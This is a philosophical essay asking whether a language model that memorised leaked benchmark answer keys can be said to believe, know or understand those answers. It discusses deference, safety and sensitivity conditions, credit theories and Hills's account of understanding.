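In *Deferential Concepts*, the philosopher François Recanati (2000) discusses a woman whose doctor tells her that she has arthritis. She tells her husband "I have arthritis", but she has no idea what arthritis is. Keith Donnellan had suggested that she believes only that she has some ailment the doctor calls "arthritis". Her belief would then be about a word, rather like a belief about which answer the key lists. Recanati replies that she believes exactly what the doctor believes. She thinks of the disease through the doctor's word for it, but her thought is about the disease, just as the doctor's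 "you" and her "I" are two ways of referring to the same woman.

Recanati writes her concept as R<sub>doctor</sub>(arthritis). The operator R takes a word and a competent user of it, and gives the concept whatever content the word has for that user. This works only if the chain of deference ends with someone who uses the word without deferring. If everybody used "elm" to mean whatever other people call an elm, the word would not refer to any tree.

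If Recanati is right, a model that doesn't understand the robe problem could still have a belief about bolts of fiber, through a chain of deference that ends with whoever wrote the answer key. Moya and Grimaltos (2013) are stricter. In *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, they argue that someone can consider a proposition true without properly believing it, and they distinguish a sentence's conventional meaning from the content of the belief that a speaker uses it to express.

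But even on Recanati's account, deference only determines what a belief is about, so someone must already have the belief. Nobody doubts that the patient has one, since she presumably worries about her arthritis and will take something for it. Whether a model has one is the point in dispute. Deference also works through public words, and the letter "C" is not a public word for Berlin.

### Belief as whatever explains behavior

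Interpretationists, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, have a direct reply to anyone who says that models have no beliefs. They hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. The system doesn't need to be conscious, and no particular part of it has to correspond to each belief. Lederman and Mahowald give three criteria for a good explanation:

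1. accuracy, meaning that its predictions are mostly right;
2. power, meaning that it makes predictions in many circumstances that one can specify independently;
3. tractability, meaning that the predictions are easy to work out.

A woman's desire for coffee helps explain her behavior because it predicts that she will stop after a few cups and probably want more tomorrow. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground has no such explanatory power, since the only sign of the desire is that the apple falls.

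Language models look more like the coffee drinker. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, the model may reply that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, the model's training and weights explain this reply completely, but nobody can use them to predict it. It is far easier to predict the reply by supposing that the model believes Lu is a historian of France. This works even when the model makes things up. If it invents a post for Lu at Harvard, one can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge.

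This is a good reply to the claim that models never believe anything, but it doesn't show that a model believes a particular leaked answer. Lederman and Mahowald point out that ELIZA, an early chatbot, might fool someone for an hour and still have no beliefs, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its behavior, including its mistakes, better than treating it as having beliefs. Even systems that have beliefs do some things their beliefs don't explain. People make slips of the tongue and invent memories, and Lederman and Mahowald allow that models have lapses too.

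ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base followed the egg problem with the robe problem, which nobody could have predicted by attributing beliefs about eggs or robes to it. The hypothesis that the model had stored the test file does predict which item came next, so an interpretationist should treat that episode as lookup. If someone gives the model the robe problem on its own, the belief hypothesis and the storage hypothesis both predict "3", and the interpretationist has to look at how the model behaves elsewhere. Since it also solved most of the items with no detected leak, it may well have both the stored string and the belief.

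### Knowing without believing

Another reply accepts that the model has no belief but denies that this rules out knowledge. It goes back to a case that the philosopher Colin Radford published in 1966. Ambardekar retells a version of it in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Tom quizzes Jean, a French Canadian who sincerely says that he knows no English history. Jean thinks he is guessing, but many of his answers are right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth, because he had once learned the dates. Radford concluded that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 but did not believe it. David Armstrong objected that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge.

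Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, presented a version of the case to people who were not philosophers. Kate has studied the date many times and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, can't recall anything and writes "1603", which she takes to be a guess. Of thirty passersby on a university campus in Wisconsin, 87% said Kate knew the date, and 37% of another thirty said she believed it. Over five stories of this general kind, the averages were 77% and 41%.

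Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the difference using Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowledge is a capacity to get something right and belief is a tendency to think and act accordingly. Kate's panic disrupts that tendency, but she still has the capacity.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, put both questions about Kate to the same people, and 18 out of 35 said that she knew but did not believe. They nevertheless reject the conclusion that she knows without believing. "Believe" can mean consciously endorsing a thought, which Kate doesn't do, or having the information available to mind, which they think she does. In their view, her panic only masks this disposition, as packing can stop a fragile glass from breaking when struck. When they worded the question to bring out the dispositional sense, people's answers fitted the traditional view that knowledge requires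 belief. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, report four more studies and argue that philosophers shouldn't take the traditional view as their starting point.

Surveys of this size show how some people use the words "know" and "believe", but they can't settle what knowledge is. Still, Kate's case is a problem for the quick argument that a model lacks knowledge because it lacks conviction. If Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel are right, a model might know without believing. If Rose and Schaffer are right, an answer drawn from memory can express a belief that the speaker doesn't consciously endorse.

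But Kate isn't merely reciting, because she understands the question and what it would mean for a queen to have died in 1603. Panic has taken away only her confidence. If she had memorized "1603" only as the sound that follows the last question, it would be much less tempting to say that she knew when Elizabeth died. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel themselves describe knowledge as information that is "available to be deployed to guide action", and a string that appears only after its original prompt isn't available in that way. Their argument could support crediting a model with knowledge if it has the information but uses it unreliably, but not if it has only the string.

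### Behavior that would separate a string from a belief

Sperber's premises, the interpretationists' predictions and Ryle's capacities all require more than repeating an answer when given the question it came with. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) uses a similar standard, looking at whether a model endorses a statement, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it.

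Paraphrase is the simplest test. An examiner can reword the robe problem, translate it or, if it is multiple-choice, shuffle the options. A model that has tied its answer to the original wording should fail. Success is harder to interpret, because the model may have solved the reworded problem afresh. That would show that it believes the answer now, but not that its earlier reply was more than recitation. Asking for the capital of Germany avoids this difficulty, since nobody can work out the answer from the question.

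Inference is a more demanding test. Someone who believes that one robe takes three bolts should be able to infer that four robes take twelve and that five bolts are too few for two. Lisa could draw similar inferences from her teacher's statement about suns, but someone reciting a Latin formula could not draw any from the formula. The examiner has to choose consequences that are unlikely to have leaked along with the item.

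How a model acts also shows whether it has a belief about the world or only about what the answer key says. Suppose a model manages a tailor's supplies and orders two bolts of blue fiber and one of white for a robe, when nobody has asked it an exam question. Although a belief about the answer key would explain an answer on an exam, it wouldn't explain that order.

Resistance to challenge is the least straightforward of these tests. Sokol and colleagues tried to talk models out of five well-established claims, including that two and two make four and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They applied social pressure and general skepticism, without any real evidence against the claims, to eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Some of the earlier models accepted that Barcelona was the capital after the researchers established that they and the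 model were friends and that friends trust each other. The newer models often held out longer, but they could also be persuaded to reject or suspend judgment on some of the claims. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these claims as core beliefs, but the models may still have believed them less firmly. Models also tend to agree with their users, so giving way may reflect that habit more than a lack of belief.

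A model's refusal to change its answer also doesn't prove that it believes the answer, because a recording would repeat "three bolts" whatever anyone said to it. A stronger sign of belief would be if the model resisted flattery but changed its answer in response to evidence, along with whatever depended on that answer. For example, if it learned that the robe needed as much white fiber as blue, it should raise its order to four bolts.

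## The view that the model is right only by luck

A model might pass all of these tests, and few people would then deny that it believes Berlin is the capital of Germany, but it could still be right only by luck. Suppose it got the belief from a leaked answer key. If the key had given Munich, training would have worked the same way, and the model would now believe just as firmly that Munich is the capital. The model has the true belief instead of the false one only because the key happened to be right.

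On this view, the model may have a true belief, and a published answer key may even justify it. The model would then be in the same position as Smith in Gettier's example.

Some luck is compatible with knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its article on epistemic luck, describes a bank teller who sees a robber's mask slip and recognizes the president of the bank. The teller saw the face by luck, but clearly knows who the robber is after seeing it. Philosophers call this evidential luck. A test file may have ended up in a model's training data by chance, but that is also evidential luck. Veritic luck, which does rule out knowledge, is being right by coincidence given the evidence one has. Anyone who holds the luck view has to show that the model's belief is veritically lucky.

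### Sensitivity

In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that a belief is knowledge only if it tracks the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states this condition, known as sensitivity, as follows: S knows p by method M only if, were p false, S would not believe p by M. In symbols,

¬p □→ ¬B(p)

where B(p) means that S believes p by that method, and □→ means "if the first were the case, the second would be". To apply the condition, we take the possible world most like the actual one in which p is false, and check whether S still believes p there.

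The closest world in which the model's belief about Berlin is false is perhaps one where Germany kept its capital in Bonn after reunification. What the model would believe in that world depends on who wrote the answer key. If the writer knew the answer or looked it up, they would have written "Bonn" and the model would have learned that, so its belief is sensitive. If the writer guessed "Berlin", they would probably have guessed the same in the other world, and the model would have believed it falsely.

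A model that would repeat a wrong answer key just as readily can still meet Nozick's sensitivity condition. The luck argument supposes that the key is different while the capital stays the same. To test for sensitivity, we have to suppose that the capital itself is different, and let the key change too if it would.

If the model believes that the key is right about Germany, that belief is insensitive, because the model would hold it even if the key were wrong. On Nozick's account, then, a model could know that Berlin is the capital and that the key gives Berlin, and still not know that the key is right. This is odd, since the third claim follows from the other two. Nozick accepted the general consequence that people can fail to know what they can see follows from things they know. Most philosophers find that hard to believe.

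Failing the condition may not rule out knowledge either. In Jonathan Vogel's counterexample, a spectator at a golf tournament knows that the 72 players won't all make a hole-in-one on one difficult hole in the first round. But if they were all about to do so, the spectator would still believe that they wouldn't.

### Safety

Partly because of such problems, Ernest Sosa, Duncan Pritchard and Timothy Williamson replaced sensitivity with safety, the condition that S could not easily have believed p falsely. Sosa's version is that if S were to believe p, p would be true:

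B(p) □→ p

This looks like the contrapositive of sensitivity, but a counterfactual conditional doesn't entail its contrapositive. In David Lewis's example, Boris wanted to go to a party but stayed away to avoid Olga, who would have gone whether or not he did. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too, since he would then have been free to go without her.

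Pritchard's version allows a few exceptions. S's belief is safe if and only if it is true in most of the nearby worlds, and all of the very closest ones, where S forms it in the same way as in the actual world. A world is nearby if little would have to change to bring it about.

Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock shows how safety excludes luck. Someone looks at a clock that reads twelve, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person's belief about the time is true and reasonable, but looking a few minutes earlier would have led to a false one. Memorized answers can be right in the same way. A model that trained on an answer key from 2019 and still names Donald Trump as president of the United States in 2026 is right, but it would have given the same answer throughout the four years when someone else was president.

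The capital of Germany rarely changes, so the safety of the model's belief depends on how easily the answer key could have been wrong. The key could easily have listed "Munich" if one person filled it in carelessly, but not if several people checked it. The model's tendency to repeat a wrong key doesn't make its belief unsafe unless such an error could easily have occurred.

### Answers that could not have been false

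Neither formula gives quite this result, and the problem is clearest in mathematics. A robe that takes two bolts of blue fiber and half as much white takes three bolts in every possible world, so there is no false case against which to test sensitivity. Nozick conceded that his condition could not apply to such truths. Any belief that the robe takes three bolts also satisfies safety, because it is true in every world, however it was formed. Roland and Cogburn argue in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths* that both conditions therefore make knowledge of necessary truths trivial.

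Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, gives the example of Paige, who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator. The calculator is broken and produces answers at random, but it shows 156, which is correct. Paige's belief meets the original safety condition, though she obviously doesn't know the answer.

Some ordinary facts cause the same problem. In an example from the philosopher John Greco, colorblind Fred looks at a frog and believes that it is green. Every frog that could easily have been there is green, so his belief is true in all nearby worlds, although he can't tell green from red. Similarly, Berlin is the capital of Germany in all nearby worlds, so even a model that carelessly guessed "Berlin" has a safe belief by Sosa's formula.

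The usual repair is to consider other beliefs that the same method could have produced. Paige could easily have read 146 off the broken calculator and believed that. Philosophers disagree about which other beliefs count. Pritchard includes any that S might have formed on the same basis, and Williamson includes those in propositions close to p, though he does little to explain closeness. Hirvelä restricts them to answers to the question that S is trying to settle. If Q is the set of possible answers to that question, the condition is roughly:

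In every nearby world, for every answer q in Q, if S believes q by the same method, then q is true.

Hirvelä, like Pritchard, allows some exceptions outside the closest worlds, and requires the method to belong to a generally reliable kind, such as using calculators. The table shows how the three conditions apply to a model trained on a correct answer key.

| Item and source of its key | Sensitivity | Safety as first stated | Safety as repaired |
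|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Germany, checked key | Met | Met | Met |
| Capital of Germany, lucky guess | Not met | Met trivially | Not met |
| Robe problem, checked key | Met trivially | Met trivially | Met |
| Robe problem, lucky guess | Met trivially | Met trivially | Not met |

Only the repaired condition separates good answer keys from lucky ones for both kinds of item, and the repair remains disputed. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's version still fails for necessary truths, and that adding an ability requirement does not help.

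### The key's error rate as a measure of luck

A model that repeats an answer key exactly has the key's error rate. If someone filled in a four-option key at random, about three quarters of the model's answers would be false, and any correct one would be luck. Repeating the key would rarely produce a false answer if specialists had written it and found nearly all their mistakes. The error rate on similar items is also the best available evidence of how easily the key's writer could have gone wrong on a particular item. Whether a correct answer is lucky therefore depends on the key's error rate, which researchers have measured for several widely used benchmarks.

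It isn't obvious how low the error rate must be. Someone who holds a lottery ticket can't know from the odds alone that it has lost, but can know by reading the result in a newspaper, even though newspapers misprint results more often than a given ticket wins. Pritchard's explanation is that the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a misprint would have to get past several editors. Critics reply that a small fault in a typesetting machine is a smaller change than seven balls landing in the right places. *Safety, The Lottery Puzzle, and Misprinted Lottery Results* (2009) argues that neither Pritchard's original condition nor a revised one solves the puzzle. Whatever the explanation, nearly everyone agrees that people learn from newspapers, so an answer key doesn't need to be more accurate than a newspaper for a reader to learn from it.

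Small risks of error also add up. If each of the 1,319 keys in the GSM8K test set had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.999<sup>1319</sup>, or about 27%. If a high chance of error is enough to make a belief unsafe, a model could know every answer in the test without being able to know that the whole key is correct. Williamson avoids this result by holding that a belief is safe when there is no close case of error at all, not when error is merely improbable. On his view, someone who safely believes each answer can safely believe them all together.

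An average error rate can also mislead, because errors may cluster. In a common philosophical example, a driver in countryside full of fake barns looks at the only real one and correctly believes it is a barn. Many hold that he doesn't know this, because any of the fakes would have produced the same belief. But Hirvelä points out that if the driver looks at a rock there, he still knows it's a rock. Similarly, a benchmark might have many wrong answer keys in law and almost none in arithmetic. Its overall error rate would then overstate the luck in an arithmetic answer and understate it in a legal one.

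### Credit and the visitor to Chicago

For virtue theories, the problem is what the model contributes to its correct answer, because they define knowledge as success that comes from the knower's own ability. Sosa calls a belief apt when it is correct because of a competence that the believer exercised in suitable conditions, and holds that apt belief is knowledge. *Knowledge and credit* (Lackey, 2008) illustrates the idea with basketball. The professional player Allen Iverson deserves credit when he makes a three-point shot, but Lackey would make one only by luck.

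This seems to count against a model that repeats a leaked answer key. The person who added one bolt to two deserves the credit for the answer "3", and the model has only stored the result.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the same ideas to models that act correctly but then explain their actions wrongly. It describes such actions as lucky and denies that they show knowledge in any robust sense. But a wrong explanation shows that an action was lucky only if the explanation describes how the model actually chose the action. Cyclists, for example, don't stay upright by luck, even though most can't correctly explain how they steer.

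Lackey rejects the credit requirement because of a case about asking for directions. Morris has just arrived at Chicago's train station and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. She has lived in the city all her life and tells him, correctly, that it is two blocks east. Morris believes her, and Lackey argues that he now knows where the tower is. But he is right almost entirely because the passerby knows Chicago, not because of his own abilities.

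Lackey builds a dilemma from this. If believers earn credit only when their belief owes a lot to their own ability, then Morris gets none, and knowledge doesn't require credit. If the belief has to owe only a little to their ability, then Morris gets some credit, but so do people in Gettier cases, who often use their abilities more than he does. The driver among the fake barns, for example, has excellent eyesight and is looking at a real barn.

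Wayne Riggs replies that Morris doesn't know, because accepting whatever a random stranger says is "terrible epistemic practice". Greco thinks Morris can know if he is a reliable receiver of testimony, able to tell good sources from bad. Lackey agrees that he needs some such ability. If he would have believed a passerby who was obviously drunk, or who told him that the Sears Tower was in France, he wouldn't know. But the ability to reject such testimony doesn't explain why he is right about the tower's exact location. If Greco requires Morris to distinguish honest, well-informed strangers from liars and people with no sense of direction, hardly anyone could meet that standard, and people could no longer learn a seatmate's name on an airplane by asking for it.

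Greco and Riggs also argue that people can share credit, and Sosa develops this idea with an example from American football. A quarterback deserves credit for a touchdown pass even though it depended on the whole team. Similarly, the hearer deserves partial credit for a belief that is correct because of a wider social group's competence. Sosa adds that in an ordinary Gettier case, the believer's competence explains why the belief exists but not why it is correct, so the believer doesn't deserve even partial credit. He accepts that the driver among the fake barns has a basic kind of knowledge.

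Lackey answers that Morris is more like a quarterback who knows not to throw to the other team but has no idea whether his receiver is well placed. She also describes Nolan, who sees what look like two sheep in a field. One is actually a goat dressed as a sheep, but a second sheep is standing behind a rock. Nolan's eyesight earns him partial credit for his true belief that there are two sheep in the field, but he still doesn't know that there are.

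This dispute gives the model a stronger claim to knowledge than the basketball comparison suggests. If Lackey is right that knowledge doesn't require credit, the model may know the answers even though the key's author worked them all out. If Sosa is right, a small contribution from the model is enough, and the weak preference for reliable sources that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in training might count as one. Riggs's stricter view denies knowledge to Morris as well as to the model.

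Lackey's own minimal conditions are a greater threat to the claim that the model knows the answers. She says that Morris must not simply take in whatever he hears, "much like a robot would". A model that ignores plain warnings about its sources, as Quinn did with Kevin, fails this condition. But ignoring reasons for doubt is a different problem from luck, and it would remain even if the answer key could not have been wrong.

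### The path from the fact to the model

If Morris had instead asked someone who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building, as Lackey imagines, he would have believed the wrong directions just as readily. The luck argument is that the model would likewise have accepted a wrong answer. But this doesn't seem to stop Morris from knowing when he asks someone who does know the city.

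Likewise, if a textbook had given the wrong date for a battle, a student using it would have learned the wrong date. Lackey makes this point about a high school student new to American history, who couldn't tell if the teacher's dates for most wars were slightly off. If being ready to believe a wrong source rules out knowledge, most of what people learn at school isn't knowledge.

When experts have checked an answer key, the model's answer depends on the fact through a series of steps. The expert writes "Berlin" because Berlin is the capital of Germany, the key lists "Berlin" because the expert wrote it, and the model gives that answer because it is in the key. By tracking the key, the model therefore tracks the truth. The model contributes little to this process, but its answer does not match the fact by coincidence.

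*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) gives a useful account of this inherited connection, though it is meant to explain when outputs are likely to be right, whereas Nozick's account sets conditions for knowledge. When people correct their records against the facts and the corrections survive into the training text, Reynolds calls the model's outputs "derivatively answerable" to those facts. The connection can be strong or weak for the same sentence. In Reynolds's example, the statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead could come from a calibrated measurement, with records and later checks that could expose an error, or from a model that produces the figure because similar numbers are common in such reports. A memorized answer key differs from the model's figure because somebody worked out the particular answers in it.

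Reynolds also identifies a real difference between the model and the student. A student can read a correction next week, but once training ends, a model without tools, documents or other feedback can't learn about new discrepancies between the world and the text. This matters for the name of a president, which can go out of date, but not for the robe problem, whose answer will never change. If the key to the robe problem were wrong, though, the model would keep the mistake until someone retrained it or gave it a way to check.

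### Careless keys and coincidences

The luck objection succeeds when the answer key was right by luck, most obviously when its author guessed. A model that learned its answer from that key is also right by luck, no matter how many websites copied it.

Careful people can also produce an answer key that is correct only by luck. Lackey describes Isabella, who spends several days on a mathematical proof. One night her roommate removes a negation sign as a joke, and the next night adds one somewhere else. The two changes cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion, but her belief in it isn't knowledge. Similarly, an annotator could miscalculate the answer to the robe problem as 4 and then mistype it as 3. A model that learned this correct answer would be right only because two mistakes canceled out.

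Other cases depend on how one describes the model's method. In an example that Hirvelä adapts from Alvin Goldman, Tom takes a thermometer at random from a box and reads his temperature correctly, unaware that all the others are faulty. His method could not easily have misled him if it is described as using this thermometer, but it very easily could have if it is described as using a thermometer from the box, and Hirvelä concludes that Tom doesn't know his temperature. A model that happened to train on the only accurate copy of a benchmark, when the web was full of corrupted ones, would be in Tom's position.

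Philosophers also disagree about near misses. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone who drinks a glass of pure water and believes that it is pure. A person nearby would have poisoned it with a tasteless toxin if she had lost the lottery, but she has just won. Neta and Rohrbaugh think that the drinker knows the water is pure, and they use the case to argue against safety. Hirvelä's condition implies that the drinker doesn't know. Suppose that a vandal was about to change "Berlin" to "Munich" in a carefully checked key, and only a failed internet connection stopped him before the file entered a training set. Whether the model knows the capital of Germany depends on who is right about the water, and the same is true of a student who had read that file.

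## The view that the model knows the answer but does not understand it

Suppose that specialists checked the answer key, nobody tampered with it, and the model knows that the robe takes three bolts. The examiner may still learn very little from the reply, because they set the problem to find out whether the model can work out quantities, and a model can know this total without doing so. On this view, memorizing a good key does give knowledge, but the model may lack understanding or skill.

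### Facts without their reasons

The standard example comes from Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring. The owner tells his young son the cause, but the boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard holds that the son knows the house burned down because of faulty wiring, and so knows why it burned down, but doesn't understand why.

The same thing happens in mathematics. A student reads in a textbook that no fraction multiplied by itself gives exactly 2. If testimony gives knowledge at all, she knows this, though she can't prove it. The proof supposes that the square of some fraction a/b, in its lowest terms, is 2. Then a² = 2b², so a is even and equals 2c for some whole number c. But then b² = 2c², so b is even too, and the fraction wasn't in its lowest terms. Someone who understands the proof can adapt it to show that no fraction squared gives 3, and can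 see why it fails for 4, where a must still be even but b need not be. The student who knows only the result about 2 can't tell from it whether the same is true of 3.

Some philosophers think testimony rarely gives understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Myles Burnyeat held that speakers often pass on knowledge by expressing it, but don't normally pass on understanding that way. But someone who explains being late by saying "traffic" does seem to pass on understanding, because the hearer already knows how traffic delays people. Similarly, a leaked worked solution might give understanding to a model that could already halve and add, while a model that couldn't might get only an answer.

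In *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?*, published by Big Questions Online, the philosopher Michael Strevens applies the distinction to Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*. Watson correctly linked Aeolic to Ancient Greek but answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities. Strevens allows that Watson knows a lot, if knowing is fast and reliable retrieval. But he thinks it understands little or nothing, because it has only statistical associations between words and no grasp of what makes its answers correct. As a boy, Strevens knew that covalent bonds hold water molecules together, though "covalent" was little more to him than an impressive word.

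This argument applies to a language model only if the model also has nothing but associations between words. Training on text doesn't guarantee that, because a good way to predict how a written sum ends is to do the sum. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a paper titled *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. A model that adds by a procedure like that is not much like Watson, but it could still answer a leaked item from memory.

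### Hills's six abilities

In "Understanding Why" (2016), Alison Hills describes what someone like the boy lacks. To understand why p is true, where q is the reason, a person must correctly believe that p because of q and also have the connection between p and q under their control, which Hills spells out as six abilities. In the robe problem, p is that the robe takes three bolts, and q is that it takes two of blue fiber and half as much white. The changed case in the table is a robe that takes six bolts of blue and a third as much white.

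| Ability | In the robe problem | Could stored text imitate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Accept a sound solution and reject one that reaches 3 by a bad step | Only in part |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Say that the white fiber takes one bolt, which makes three with the blue | Yes, if the solution leaked too |
| Conclude p from q | Get from the amounts of fiber to three bolts | Yes |
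| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Work out that the changed robe takes eight bolts | No |
| Given p, supply q as the reason | Asked why the robe takes three bolts, give the amounts of each fiber | Yes |
| Supply the reason in a similar case | Asked why the changed robe takes eight, say that two white bolts go with the six blue | No |

A model that has memorized the problem with its worked solution can therefore appear to have half of these abilities. Hills asks for an explanation in the person's own words to rule out recitation, but models reword text so easily that new wording is weak evidence of understanding. Concluding p from q is no better a test, because the leaked item gives those same amounts followed by that same total.

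Following an explanation is harder to fake. Suppose an examiner shows the model a solution that has the correct final answer, 3, but contains a multiplication error: "half of two is one, and two times one is three". A model that approves the solution because it ends in 3 hasn't followed it.

The changed cases are the most informative, which is why experimenters use altered and fresh problems. A model that has only the stored item has no way to work out that the answer to the changed robe problem is eight. If it answered "3" again, that would count against its understanding of the original sum but not against its knowledge of the original answer, because a person can know the answer to one problem without knowing the answer to another.

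Emily Sullivan objects that abilities can't distinguish understanding from knowledge, because ordinary knowledge requires them too. To know that a traffic light is red, a driver must be able to tell when it isn't. This is a fair objection to the view that knowledge is passive storage. But the driver only has to keep track of one light, whereas Hills's abilities concern how one fact bears on others. The boy could reliably tell whether his house was on fire and still not see how the wiring could cause a fire.

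### Skill without understanding

People can also be skilled at something without understanding it. Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques* describes a simple test about force, written in everyday language, that Mazur gave his introductory physics class at Harvard in 1990. His students could solve complicated textbook problems, and they could recite Newton's third law and apply it in calculations. The law implies that two colliding vehicles push on each other equally hard, yet many students who take such courses say that a heavy truck pushes harder on a light car than the car pushes on the truck. Two-thirds of Mazur's class turned out not to have grasped the basic ideas. One student asked whether to answer "according to what you taught me, or how I usually think about these things".

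Mazur said that his students had been solving problems by rote. They were still much better off than someone who has memorized only the answers, because they could solve a textbook problem with new numbers. An examiner who saw their results on such problems would have been right to conclude that they could do that kind of calculation, but wrong to conclude that they understood force. If they had memorized only the answers, both conclusions would have been wrong.

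### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. *Knowing How* (Cath 2019) gives dancing the tango, riding a bike and solving a certain equation as examples of knowing how to do something. A student can know that the solution of an equation is 7 without knowing how to solve it.

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argues that knowing facts, however many, does not amount to having a skill. He imagines a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him, as a further fact, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and the teacher could go on adding facts of this kind forever. In Ryle's view, the pupil lacks the ability to reason from what he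 knows, and another premise can't supply it.

The same is true of answers to word problems. Someone could memorize every answer in the GSM8K test set and still be unable to halve a number. The robe problem is a sample item, so the examiner wants to find out whether the model knows how to solve problems of that kind. Answering a target item, such as the capital of Germany, doesn't require a method.

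The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes Ryle's position as the received view, but intellectualists disagree and hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. According to Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, intellectualists think a person knows how to do a task when they know a true answer to the question of how they could do it themselves. For the robe problem, a true answer would be "halve the blue and add the result to the blue". That fact is different from the one in the answer key, so an intellectualist can also deny that the key teaches the skill.

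Whether the model knows how to do a task depends largely on what the task is, though. If the task is to answer one particular item, repeating the stored solution is also a way to do it. A model that has memorized a test arguably knows how to pass it, but the examiner wanted to find out whether the model could solve problems that aren't on the test.

### Understanding as more knowledge

Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, rejects the idea that the boy has knowledge but lacks something further called understanding. She argues that a person understands why something happened if and only if they know why it happened, and that understanding it better just means knowing more about it.

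Sliwa's account of the fire starts with what the father and son already know. The father knows that frayed cables can throw sparks, that heaters can set curtains alight and that people sometimes burn down their own houses for the insurance. When he hears that the wiring was faulty, he can rule out the heater and insurance fraud. The son may be able to rule out only arson, and for all he knows the television exploded. The father learns more from the same words, so in Sliwa's view he understands more than his son, who still understands a little.

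If the boy has no idea at all what faulty wiring is, Sliwa agrees that he doesn't understand the fire. But then, she says, he doesn't know that faulty wiring caused it either. He knows only that something the adults call "faulty wiring" did. (Recanati, who credited the woman with a real belief about arthritis, would presumably be more generous to him.)

Sliwa also appeals to ordinary speech. It sounds contradictory to say that a mechanic understands why a car broke down but doesn't know why. However, it sounds fine to say that the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, which is awkward for her view. She suggests that people who say this may mean only that he knows that a certain sentence is true, or the contrast between the two words may raise the standard for understanding.

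On her view, understanding is a matter of degree, with no sharp point at which it begins. A model that has stored only the total knows next to nothing about why the robe takes three bolts. It would know more if it also knew that the white fiber takes one bolt, and more still if it knew that the total for robes of this kind is always one and a half times the amount of blue fiber.

Ryle's pupil is a problem for this account. A model could store the rule that the total is one and a half times the blue and still reply "3" instead of "6" when a robe takes four bolts of blue, because it doesn't apply the rule. Sliwa could say that such a model has stored a sentence and doesn't really know the rule, but this reply makes using a rule part of knowing it and so brings her close to Hills. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, argues against Sliwa that knowledge is neither necessary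 nor sufficient for understanding.

The claim that knowledge isn't necessary for understanding rests on cases of luck. In one of Hills's examples, a school receives a batch of wildly inaccurate history books, and a student happens to get the only accurate copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the student understands why he was evil but doesn't know why, because she could easily have had a different book. If Hills is right, a model that trained on the only accurate copy of a benchmark might understand a worked solution without knowing that it was correct.

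Sliwa replies that people often know things through luck of this kind. For example, a detective about to charge the wrong man notices a tiny clue only because a spider walks over it, and then works out who the murderer is. Hardly anyone would deny that she knows who did it. Sliwa thinks the same is true of the reader of the accurate book. That seems right if the book gives the reader real evidence, but it is less obvious if the book only asserts the answer.

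### Answers that are both remembered and derivable

In the cases so far, the model has memorized an answer it cannot derive. Many models could also derive the answers they have memorized. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, for example, could probably have solved many of the GSM8K items it had memorized. The same is often true of people. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but could work it out by repeated addition, and mathematicians quote familiar results that they could prove.

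What a person's knowledge rests on depends on how they formed the belief and why they still hold it. Suppose that Ines proved as a student that no fraction squared gives 2, and now just remembers the result. Tobias read it in a book and has never proved it, though he could do so in a minute. In "Content Preservation", Burge argued that memory can preserve a result along with its original justification, without becoming new evidence for it. On that account, Ines's knowledge still rests on her proof. Tobias's knowledge rests on the book, because his ability to prove the result isn't why he believes it.

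A model that can add but took "3" from a leaked answer key is like Tobias. It would be more like Ines if it had retained an answer that it worked out itself during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward correct solutions.

To tell whether an answer came from memory or reasoning, it is better to ask what would happen if the two disagreed than what would happen without the memory. If the book had contained a misprint, Tobias would have repeated it unless he stopped to check. But if he had forgotten the book, he would have proved the theorem and given the same answer, even though his actual answer came from the book. Similarly, if a copy of the model trained without the leaked item also replies "3", this shows that the copy could solve the problem, but not how the original model reached its answer.

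An answer may sometimes come from both memory and calculation. A person who recalls that 7 × 8 is 56 and quickly confirms it by adding has two grounds for believing it, either of which would be enough. In a language model, stored text and a calculation might both raise the probability of the same next token.

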